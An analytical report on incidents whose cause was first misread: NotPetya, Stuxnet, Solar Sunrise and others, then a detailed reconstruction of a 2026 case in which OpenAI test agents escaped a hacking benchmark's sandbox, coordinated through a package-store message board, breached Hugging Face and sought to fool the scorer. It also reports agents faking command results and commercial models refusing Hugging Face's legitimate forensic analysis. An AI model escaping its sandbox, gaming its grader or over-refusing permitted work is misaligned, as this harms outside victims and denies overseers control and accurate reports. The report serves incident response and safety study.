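The ransomware interpretation lasted about a day. *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (Suiche, 2017) compared the code of the 2016 and 2017 versions. The 2016 version read each disk block before changing it and stored the contents in a form the attackers could reverse. The 2017 version did this only for the first block and overwrote the next 18. Suiche conceded that those 18 blocks held little of value on most machines. The overwriting was therefore better evidence of the attackers' intent than of victims' losses.

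Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reached the same conclusion from stronger evidence. The ransom screen displayed an "installation ID" for victims to send to the attackers. In earlier versions of Petya, the ID contained encrypted information that let the attackers work out the victim's key. In NotPetya, the ID was random characters, so the attackers could not get a key from it and paying could not restore a disk.

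In principle, the attackers could have unlocked individual files. The malware encrypted these separately and left the key, itself encrypted with the attackers' public key, in a text file on the machine. But victims soon had no way to contact the attackers, because the email provider had closed the attackers' account, as Tom's Hardware's *Petya Ransomware Campaign May Have Been Neither Of Those Things* reported.

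Cisco Talos had doubts about NotPetya from the first hours because of an earlier case, not because of the code. Earlier in 2017, it had helped organisations against attackers who tried to install a wiper, a program that destroys data, and who switched to ransomware when security software blocked the wiper. For analysts who knew this, a ransom note on a Ukrainian computer was weak evidence that a criminal was responsible, weaker than it would have been in a country without that history.

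Analysts knew what the malware did within a day and how it had got in within a week, but finding the culprit took longer, as Rid and Buchanan would expect. ESET had linked the attack to a group it calls TeleBots by 4 July. The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

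### What the ransomware reading changed

The experts in the Merck case reported that some victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. That sum is trivial compared with the attack's worldwide cost, which CyberScoop puts at up to $10 billion.

The misreading did little harm at first because the urgent work was the same for ransomware and for a wiper. On the first day, Microsoft told customers to install the March patch, turn off an old file-sharing protocol and consider blocking the network ports that the malware used. Even a correct diagnosis would have come too late for Merck, which had lost 10,000 machines in a minute and a half.

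The difference affected the clean-up. A company that believes it has had ordinary ransomware may restore its backups and go back to work. But some of M.E.Doc's customers had been running a backdoor on and off since April that collected their passwords. ESET advised all M.E.Doc customers to change their email and proxy passwords, and warned that the backdoor was suited to espionage as well as sabotage.

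Cisco Talos saw a warning in the attackers' willingness to give up, in one morning, a route into most Ukrainian businesses. It thought they probably would not have done so unless they had another route or could easily get one, and it advised organisations with ties to Ukraine to put software like M.E.Doc on a separate, closely watched network. The inference about another route depends on the attackers being saboteurs with further plans, and a company that had decided the attack was ransomware would have had little reason to make it.

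### The target and the bystanders

The British government named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as NotPetya's primary targets and blamed the malware's "indiscriminate design" for its spread elsewhere. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. But the malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. Russian military intelligence is very unlikely to have wanted that. The attack on Ukraine was deliberate, and much of the harm elsewhere looks reckless.

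It is unclear whether multinationals with a Ukrainian office were targets or bystanders. The attackers had those companies' EDRPOU numbers (Ukrainian company identifiers) and could have looked up who they were. Cisco Talos counts organisations that chose to do business in Ukraine among the targets. Merck's computers would have failed in the same way whether it was a target, a bystander or something in between.

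The bystanders suffered large losses. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost $300 million. It reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to Paganini's *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack* (2018). Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost access to its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

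These figures aren't fully consistent. The American indictment puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large US drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion, which is less than Merck alone was claiming. The $10 billion total is best read as a rough guess.

### Who pays for an act of war

The classification that mattered most to Merck came later, in a court case over whether its insurers had to cover its NotPetya losses. Its 26 "all risks" property policies covered any loss they did not specifically exclude, up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. One exclusion was for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, so Merck would have to bear the loss itself if NotPetya counted as such action.

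Merck reported its loss in July 2017. The insurers first raised the exclusion in March 2018, a month after Britain and the United States blamed Russia. In August 2018, most of them refused to pay. Many settled during the litigation. By the appeal, eight insurers and about $699 million remained.

The courts never ruled on attribution. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that the attackers were very likely working for Russia, and the parties disputed that finding. But the Appellate Division held in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action, so it did not cover an attack on a supplier of accounting software to civilian customers, whoever was behind it. The judges rejected the insurers' argument that "hostile" covered any government act done out of ill will, saying that this stretched the word to its limit.

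In the older cases that the judges reviewed, the exclusion depended on whether the loss came out of a war, and it made little difference whether the victim was the intended target. During the Vietnam War, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it. Nobody had aimed at the plant, but the exclusion applied because dropping the flare was part of a military operation. In another case, two armed men hijacked a Pan Am airliner to Beirut, and an explosion later destroyed it after the passengers and crew had got off. The exclusion did not apply, even though the destruction was deliberate.

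On that test, NotPetya is closer to the milk plant than the ruling suggests. The White House had called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, and said it demonstrated Russia's involvement in the conflict there. The court described it as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The White House chose its words to make an accusation, while the judges had to read an insurance exclusion narrowly and resolve doubts in the policyholder's favour. Responders have no such default answer when the evidence is unclear during an incident.

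Insurers have proposed new war exclusions, and *Merck's War Exclusion Appeal Win May Shift Policy Language* (Gross, 2023) reports lawyers' view that the ruling could lead to new policy wording. If a policy explicitly excluded state-backed cyberattacks, coverage would depend on who was behind the attack. Merck's policies also covered computer failures without physical damage only when they resulted directly from "a malicious act directed at" the policyholder. That clause would not cover an AI agent deleting a database by mistake, and lawyers could dispute whether it covered an agent doing so in pursuit of its own goal.

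### Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges

NotPetya's victims knew they had been attacked, but an attack on Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, looked like faulty equipment for about a year.

In November 2009, the plant had 8,692 installed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. By February 2010, Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service, according to an analysis of inspectors' reports that The Christian Science Monitor described. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) observe that this model, the IR-1, often broke, and that outside observers had often blamed the plant's troubles on mechanical or operational problems. The number removed was higher than they expected, but the plant had already been performing badly for some time.

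The real cause was Stuxnet, malware that took over the plant's control system and made the centrifuges spin so fast that they began to break. CBS News, citing an analysis by the security firm Symantec, reported that the malware also fed the plant's computers false signals, so the operators thought the machines were running normally. The attackers therefore controlled the operators' main source of evidence about the fault.

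The correction had to come from somewhere else. Zetter recounts that the cause stayed a mystery until researchers found a handful of malicious files on a computer. Iranian officials had confirmed the attack by the autumn of 2010, and in December Albright and colleagues connected it to the missing centrifuges. Even then, they wrote only that Stuxnet could have been the cause. (All of this comes from outsiders, and the plant's own engineers may have suspected sabotage earlier.)

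An older, subtler version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one part of the plant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking so many that the operator grew suspicious. If that version worked, the operator misread the damage for nearly three years.

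Ordinary failures were so common that each additional breakage was about as likely without an attack as with one, which helped the attackers stay hidden. An AI agent that sabotages work in a system where agents often make mistakes would have the same advantage.

### The water pump in Illinois

A year after Iran confirmed the attack, officials in the United States made the reverse mistake. In November 2011, a pump failed at a small water district in Springfield, Illinois. A state fusion centre, an office created after the September 2001 attacks to share intelligence, reported that hackers from Russia had broken into the district's control system and sabotaged the pump. Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'* dates the report to 10 November. Someone leaked it, and journalists soon called the failure the first successful cyberattack on an American utility.

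The evidence for an attack was a burnt-out pump and a login from Russia. A contractor had logged in while travelling there some months earlier, and a phone call to the contractor could have established this.

On 22 November, 12 days after the report, a cyber response team at the Department of Homeland Security announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. The team also found no sign of stolen credentials and said the first report was based on "raw, unconfirmed data", according to the notice reproduced by Krebs on Security.

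A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the records behind it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs* quotes a senior official who made this point. Many utilities keep logs too sparse to show whether anyone broke in. The Illinois utility had good logs, so an intruder would probably have left a trace, and the absence of one was strong evidence against a break-in.

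Even after the correction, while the department was publicly blaming the fusion centre, its intelligence office was repeating the false claim in a report to Congress and the intelligence agencies (Zetter 2012, citing a Senate investigation). Nobody retaliated against Russia, so the mistake mostly caused public alarm and took up investigators' time. It would have been more dangerous if the two countries had already been close to conflict.

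### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders began breaking into unclassified military computers. The FBI named the case Solar Sunrise. *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an FBI message to its field offices, cites the scale and timing of the intrusions as reasons for major concern.

Early on, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Clinton that a real cyber war could be starting and that Iraq might be behind it. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reported that the break-ins seemed to come first from Harvard and then from institutions in Utah and Texas, and that officials did not know where they really started or how many people were involved. Hamre also called them the most organised and systematic attack on American military systems to date.

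The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California. According to the National Security Archive, they worked under the direction of a teenager in Israel. A court-ordered wiretap led investigators to the two Californians, and agents searched their homes on 25 February. FBI records show that both confessed in front of their parents. The intrusions had started on 1 February, so correcting the initial misreading took just over three weeks.

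The method of entry pointed away from a state, or at least did not point towards one. The intruders used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system for which a patch had been available for months, according to The Register (2000). A government could have used it, but so could any competent amateur. The timing was more persuasive than it should have been. Iraq had an obvious motive in February 1998, but so many people could attempt a break-in that an attack in any month would coincide with some crisis.

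Still, the response to Solar Sunrise was partly a success. Hamre presented Iraq as a possibility, and officials spent the time on wiretaps and searches, which left every other option open. Striking Iraq over the intrusions would have been the serious mistake, and officials could not have reversed it three weeks later.

### Olympic Destroyer's forged fingerprint

The people who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea tried to make the attack look like someone else's work, whereas the Californian teenagers were mistaken for Iraq without intending it.

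On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) says it paralysed IT systems ahead of the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. Analysts soon found similarities to earlier malware, but these suggested different attackers. SecurityWeek reported links to North Korea, Russia and China.

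The North Korean link looked by far the strongest. Windows programs often contain a "Rich header", a block of data that records features of the tools used to build them and can work like a fingerprint. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's finding that the header in the malware's data-wiping component was a 100% match with known components from Lazarus, a North Korean group. It matched no other file Kaspersky had, malicious or clean.

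Kaspersky rejected the match after finding that the header did not fit the program it was attached to. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file, and Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had done this deliberately. It announced the false flag on 9 March, four weeks after the attack. In October 2020, the UK government said that the GRU had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The American charges over NotPetya also covered this attack.

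How much a perfect match proves depends on how hard it is to fake, and anyone who has a copy of Lazarus's malware has a copy of the header. The header is therefore like the clues in the loss-table example that the agent can write itself. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker does best by posing as someone whom the victim already suspects, which also made North Korea a good choice of scapegoat.

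Some analysts declined to name a culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, judged that the overlaps gave many leads but no conclusive attribution, and that such a mixture might itself be a sign of a false flag. This was useful when nobody could yet prove who was responsible. The sabotage did its damage on the day, but the false trail mainly took up analysts' time, partly because of this caution.

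### CrowdStrike, where the first answer was right

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world began to crash. The crashes took television stations off air, disrupted flights and led hospitals to cancel appointments. On the same day, CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software protects computers against hackers, identified the cause as a faulty update it had sent out.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. More than eight million devices crashed in that time, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* traced the crashes to a logic error in one file, Channel File 291, and ruled out a rival theory that empty data in the file had caused them. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the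 file and kept working.

For the victims, the first few minutes of the CrowdStrike outage would have looked much like NotPetya, because in both cases a trusted program updated itself and Windows machines across a company failed together. CrowdStrike knew it had made the change, so it could compare the release time with the first crashes and withdraw the update. In the NotPetya attack, an intruder was controlling the server of M.E.Doc's maker, which had made no change of its own that morning. It took outside investigators, who reached Ukraine two days later, to find the intruder's login in the records, and by then the attackers had overwritten the altered settings file.

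An AI developer that was monitoring its model could match an outage to the model's activity as quickly as CrowdStrike matched the crashes to its update. If someone had stolen the model or hijacked it with planted instructions, the developer's position would be closer to M.E.Doc's.

Because they knew the cause, CrowdStrike's customers did not have to search for an intruder, but they still had to repair their computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

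### The cases compared

The last two columns of the table separate the harm the incident caused from the harm the misreading added. The added harm is usually much smaller and much harder to measure.

| Incident | First reading | Time to correction | What corrected it | Harm from the incident | Added by the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Criminal ransomware | About a day for the purpose; almost eight months for governments to name Russia | Code comparison and the random installation ID | Up to $10 billion by some estimates | Useless ransom payments; perhaps stolen passwords left unchanged |
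| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Unreliable centrifuges | About a year, or nearly three from the older version | Malicious files on a computer | About 1,000 centrifuges | More time for the attack to continue |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Russian hack | 12 days | Good logs with no trace of an intruder | One pump | Public alarm; a false report to Congress |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Possibly Iraq | Just over three weeks | A wiretap, searches and confessions | Break-ins to unclassified military systems | A warning of war to the president |
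| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, among others | Four weeks | A header that did not fit its program | Thousands of disrupted computers | Mostly analysts' time |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update (correct) | None needed | The vendor's own release record | More than eight million crashed devices | None |

Five of these six first readings were wrong or doubtful, but that proportion doesn't indicate how often first readings are wrong in general. Those five incidents are famous because people misread them, while the ordinary outages that engineers diagnose correctly every day get little attention. The cases were also chosen partly for variety, so the table can't show whether mistaking an attack for a fault is more common than the reverse.

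The correction times are also biased, because the table includes only misreadings that someone eventually corrected. The older version of Stuxnet nearly went unnoticed, and a sabotage campaign that did go unnoticed would still be recorded as a series of equipment failures. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need organisations to record their first explanation of every incident, including routine ones, and then compare each explanation with what investigators later found.

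## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion, decision by decision

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew for another week that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Until then, OpenAI treated its agents' behaviour as a software security problem, and Hugging Face thought an unknown party was using AI to attack it.

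Both companies later published detailed accounts of what they had seen and done. The record is weakest on OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI is almost the only source for them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning on site at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident from the investigation.

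The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store. Artifactory was connected to the internet, and the agents got out through it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

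| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | |
| 27 June | An alert; staff let the test continue | |
| 4–7 July | Outage, repair and restart | |
| 11–13 July | No alarm about the intrusion | Agents break in; staff lock them out |
| 16–17 July | Asks Hugging Face whether its data is safe | Discloses an attack by an unknown party |
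| 19 July | A new alert; staff begin stopping the test | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirms that its attacker had the same ones |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the research model and its relatives | Publishes a technical timeline |

### The warnings in May and June

The behaviour started during training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but found that it could write files to Artifactory. Four days later, an agent on another task left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet, partly with the help of what they had read in these notes.

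Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say how the team explained this. If the team had judged it a malfunction, the natural step would have been to remove the impossible tasks and close the connection. Suspecting adversarial action by the AI would have given it reason to stop the training run as well.

The delay left a security hole open, and it also mattered because training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for the persistent model to 11 June. That model could read what earlier agents had left on the board. OpenAI later found that its agents' attempts to probe their surroundings had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model,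 and that training had sometimes rewarded those attempts.

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open connections. The on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible reason is that the alarm seemed to have an innocent cause, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

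The staff attributed the activity correctly but had no good explanation of its cause, because a hacking test does not explain why agents with separate assignments were writing to one another. If they had treated the activity as a sandbox fault, they would have paused the run until they fixed it. If they had suspected that the agents were working against their restrictions, they would also have copied the messages and checked what else the agents had touched. That check might well have revealed that agents had taken administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before.

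Pausing an ExploitGym run would have done little harm because no customer depended on it, whereas halting the model in the billing-service example was a serious loss because customers did. Even a small probability of adversarial AI action would therefore have justified pausing to investigate.

### The repair that left the behaviour alone

Over the following week, the agents installed add-ons that let them run commands inside Artifactory. Their traffic overwhelmed it, and it went down late on 4 July. Responders who investigated on 5 July found a user account, package repositories and add-ons that no one had authorised, and concluded that Artifactory had been compromised at administrator level.

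They treated it as a security team would treat any compromised server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement with the known route to administrator rights closed. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

These repairs were sensible whatever the cause, but the restart was safe only if the cause was the flaw in Artifactory. The agents had looked for flaws because they were stuck, and the repairs didn't change that. OpenAI later found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the later message board were among those 198. Some of the 198 probably have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

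The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents were on the internet again. By the following afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names because they could create folders without special permission.

If the responders had assumed the incident was adversarial action by the AI, they would have kept ExploitGym off after the server was ready, read the old messages and asked why the agents had written them. OpenAI says that the leaders of the response didn't grasp the significance of the board at the time, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June. On 26 August, the company wrote in its summary that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, and in its technical report that they "could" have.

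Accounts also differ on whether the first message board survived. Willison's timeline states that OpenAI deleted the messages. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's assurance that the switch to a new Artifactory erased them, and OpenAI's summary describes this as a side effect of the rebuild. But the technical report states that OpenAI "preserved" the old server's storage. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI kept a copy of the disk while the live board disappeared. The report also dates the first post on the old board to the minute, which suggests that some record survived. Even so, a preserved disk helps responders only if they have a reason to read it before they restart the test.

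### What Hugging Face saw

The new round of tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. They later used it as a base. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On Saturday 11 July, agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, first to read secrets from its servers and then to run commands on them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single process to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

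The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. The harm to customers was much smaller. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions, starting on 9 July with activity on the outside base.

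Hugging Face detected the compromise with a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alarms. The warning apparently did not summon anyone quickly enough. Among the improvements the company announced was a change that makes a serious alert page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which implies that this had not happened over the weekend of the attack. (OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 19 July and its outage on 4 July also came at weekends.)

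On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face revoked the agents' access and asked Modal to shut them out of the outside base. By then the attack had lost most of its force. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an external process ended their runs. The lockout worked on the remaining agents. One of them attributed the errors to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait.

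But Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. On the same day, agents broke into OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory and stole a key that let them create administrator credentials.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. It said that it did not know which model was involved and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It seems to have assumed that somebody had directed the agents to attack it, which would make the incident misuse. There was evidence for this, including one agent's attempt to slip a malicious change into a private code repository by labelling it routine diagnostics, as a human intruder might.

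The assumption did little harm to the clean-up. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, all of which it would also have needed to do for an escaped agent. The assumption had more effect on whom the company contacted. If Hugging Face had suspected a runaway test, it would have asked the large AI developers to search their outgoing traffic, and OpenAI might then have found its agents before they did further damage on 19 July.

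Some clues did point to a test. The five datasets had names and files that suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside base, including answers submitted to an evaluation. OpenAI's Artifactory address also turned up in the investigation. It is unclear how much of this Hugging Face had understood by 16 July. The address would have been ambiguous in any case, because an attacker could have been routing traffic through a hacked OpenAI server or planting false evidence, as with Olympic Destroyer's copied header.

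### The models that would not help

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the commercial models that would not process Hugging Face's attack data were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work, which involved sending them large numbers of real attack commands.

In effect, the safety filters treated the victim as a case of misuse, while the agents that had produced the commands were running with OpenAI's filters turned off.

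Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company. It is unclear how much the refusals delayed the investigation, but a smaller victim without powerful hardware of its own could have been unable to continue. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work about a week after the attack ended, once the two companies had connected the incidents.

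### How the two cases became one

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Its working explanation was that someone had broken into a supplier.

OpenAI's agents were still attacking its own network at that point. Less than two weeks earlier, its responders had found an administrator-level compromise of a service that test agents used. Hugging Face was now describing a swarm of agents that appeared to run on a tool for security research. Someone aware of both facts might have searched OpenAI's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face. But the resemblance is much easier to see in hindsight, and the leaders who handled the outage had not understood that the agents were working together.

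The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained full control of an underlying server. Responders who had expected hostile agents might have halted the test before investigating. But an alert about access rights can have many ordinary causes, and OpenAI did not yet see a connection to Hugging Face.

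Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Evicting the earlier agents had not been enough, because the key and code they left behind were still usable.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and they contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. It also recognised the storage account and OpenAI's Artifactory address from its own investigation. These matches identified the attacker without any analysis of style or motive, but they required evidence from both companies.

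The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible and said its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This is true of the alert on 19 July, but connecting that alert to the intrusion required information from Hugging Face.

As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent framework was responsible. Schneier thinks that if the model had belonged to a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The danger was probably greatest in the few days before anyone knew who was responsible, when a government could have blamed whichever rival it already suspected. Baliga and colleagues' model predicts that kind of error. In this case the two firms could compare records, which companies in rival countries are much less likely to do.

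### Shutting the model down

At first, OpenAI dealt with the test. On 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. They also cut off Artifactory and most of the research environment's other routes to the internet.

Over the next few days, OpenAI acted on the possibility that the model was dangerous outside ExploitGym too, in which case blocking the test would not be enough. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the persistent model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights, the files that contain the trained model. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more version that they had found still running.

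The loss table in the billing example treated halting every copy as a single action. In this intrusion, it took ten days from the alert on 19 July, even though the company controlled all the copies and wanted to stop them. A victim who asks a developer for such a halt in the first hour cannot assume it will be complete.

The shutdown also made the cause harder to study. Wijk and colleagues could not query the persistent model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. While that lasted, nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to see which conditions produced the attack. The shutdown was reasonable for containment, but it left investigators dependent on the transcripts.

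OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. It did delay research, and in late August OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold.

### What the agents were after

By the end of August there were three accounts of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face inferred in its July timeline that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. It fits the datasets the agents took, and most investigators would probably conclude the same from the victim's records.

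Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper on the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked and how to fool it.

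OpenAI's August account falls in between. It still names the search for solutions online as a main cause, but adds that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because they were thinking about the scorer. The intrusion gained them nothing, since the check they feared did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test and they could have passed by submitting their flags.

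The evidence only moderately favours METR and Redwood's reading. They used an AI classifier to analyse 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check the classifier's work carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The stronger argument is that agents that could already generate the correct flag had little need to steal one.

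If the agents were trying to get solutions, keeping answer keys out of reach would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to defeat the scorer, the systems most at risk were OpenAI's own, which ran the test. The agents did direct much of their effort at those systems. They tried to substitute easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, and on 19 July an agent took over part of a live test environment.

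None of the three accounts describes agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud provider a destructive request, they asked it to simulate the result rather than carry out the action. This caution alone is weak evidence about motive, since a human spy would also avoid breaking things, but it is stronger evidence when combined with the reasoning traces.

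Later evidence contradicts Forlini's suggestion that the agents may not have regarded their actions as cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical. A few declined to take part. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, they found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

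The agents knew they were exceeding their task, which strengthens the case for calling the intrusion adversarial AI action, but faults in the set-up also made the intrusion far more likely. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym-style tests and found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given ChatGPT's standard instructions and tools. Even with that reduction, a rare behaviour may still occur with tens of thousands of agents running at once.

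### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI had systems that checked models' reasoning traces for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that the current version of these systems would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible as far as detection goes. The agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. Wijk and colleagues saw many plans to fool the automated scorer, very few to hide from humans, and no evidence that agents disguised their reasoning. The reasoning traces may even have been more reliable than the records of what the agents did, because agents faked command results in at least 96 of the transcripts, mostly as small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both findings could be correct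 if the monitors use a different set of logs.

But OpenAI tested its monitors after the incident, once it had improved them using knowledge of exactly what these agents had done. The result shows that the monitors recognise this incident, but a future one could look different. OpenAI has not reported how many false alarms the same settings would have raised across its other hacking tests, where talk of exploits is normal.

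An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. A conventional security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the staff who responded found the message board, identified the test and let it run. A reasoning monitor would have given them better evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but they would still have needed a reason to stop the test based on that evidence. OpenAI's new rules on pausing suspect activity are meant to provide one.

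## Other AI incidents whose cause was disputed or revised

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, faster than any human team could. A victim with only its own logs could easily have mistaken the attack for an AI system acting alone.

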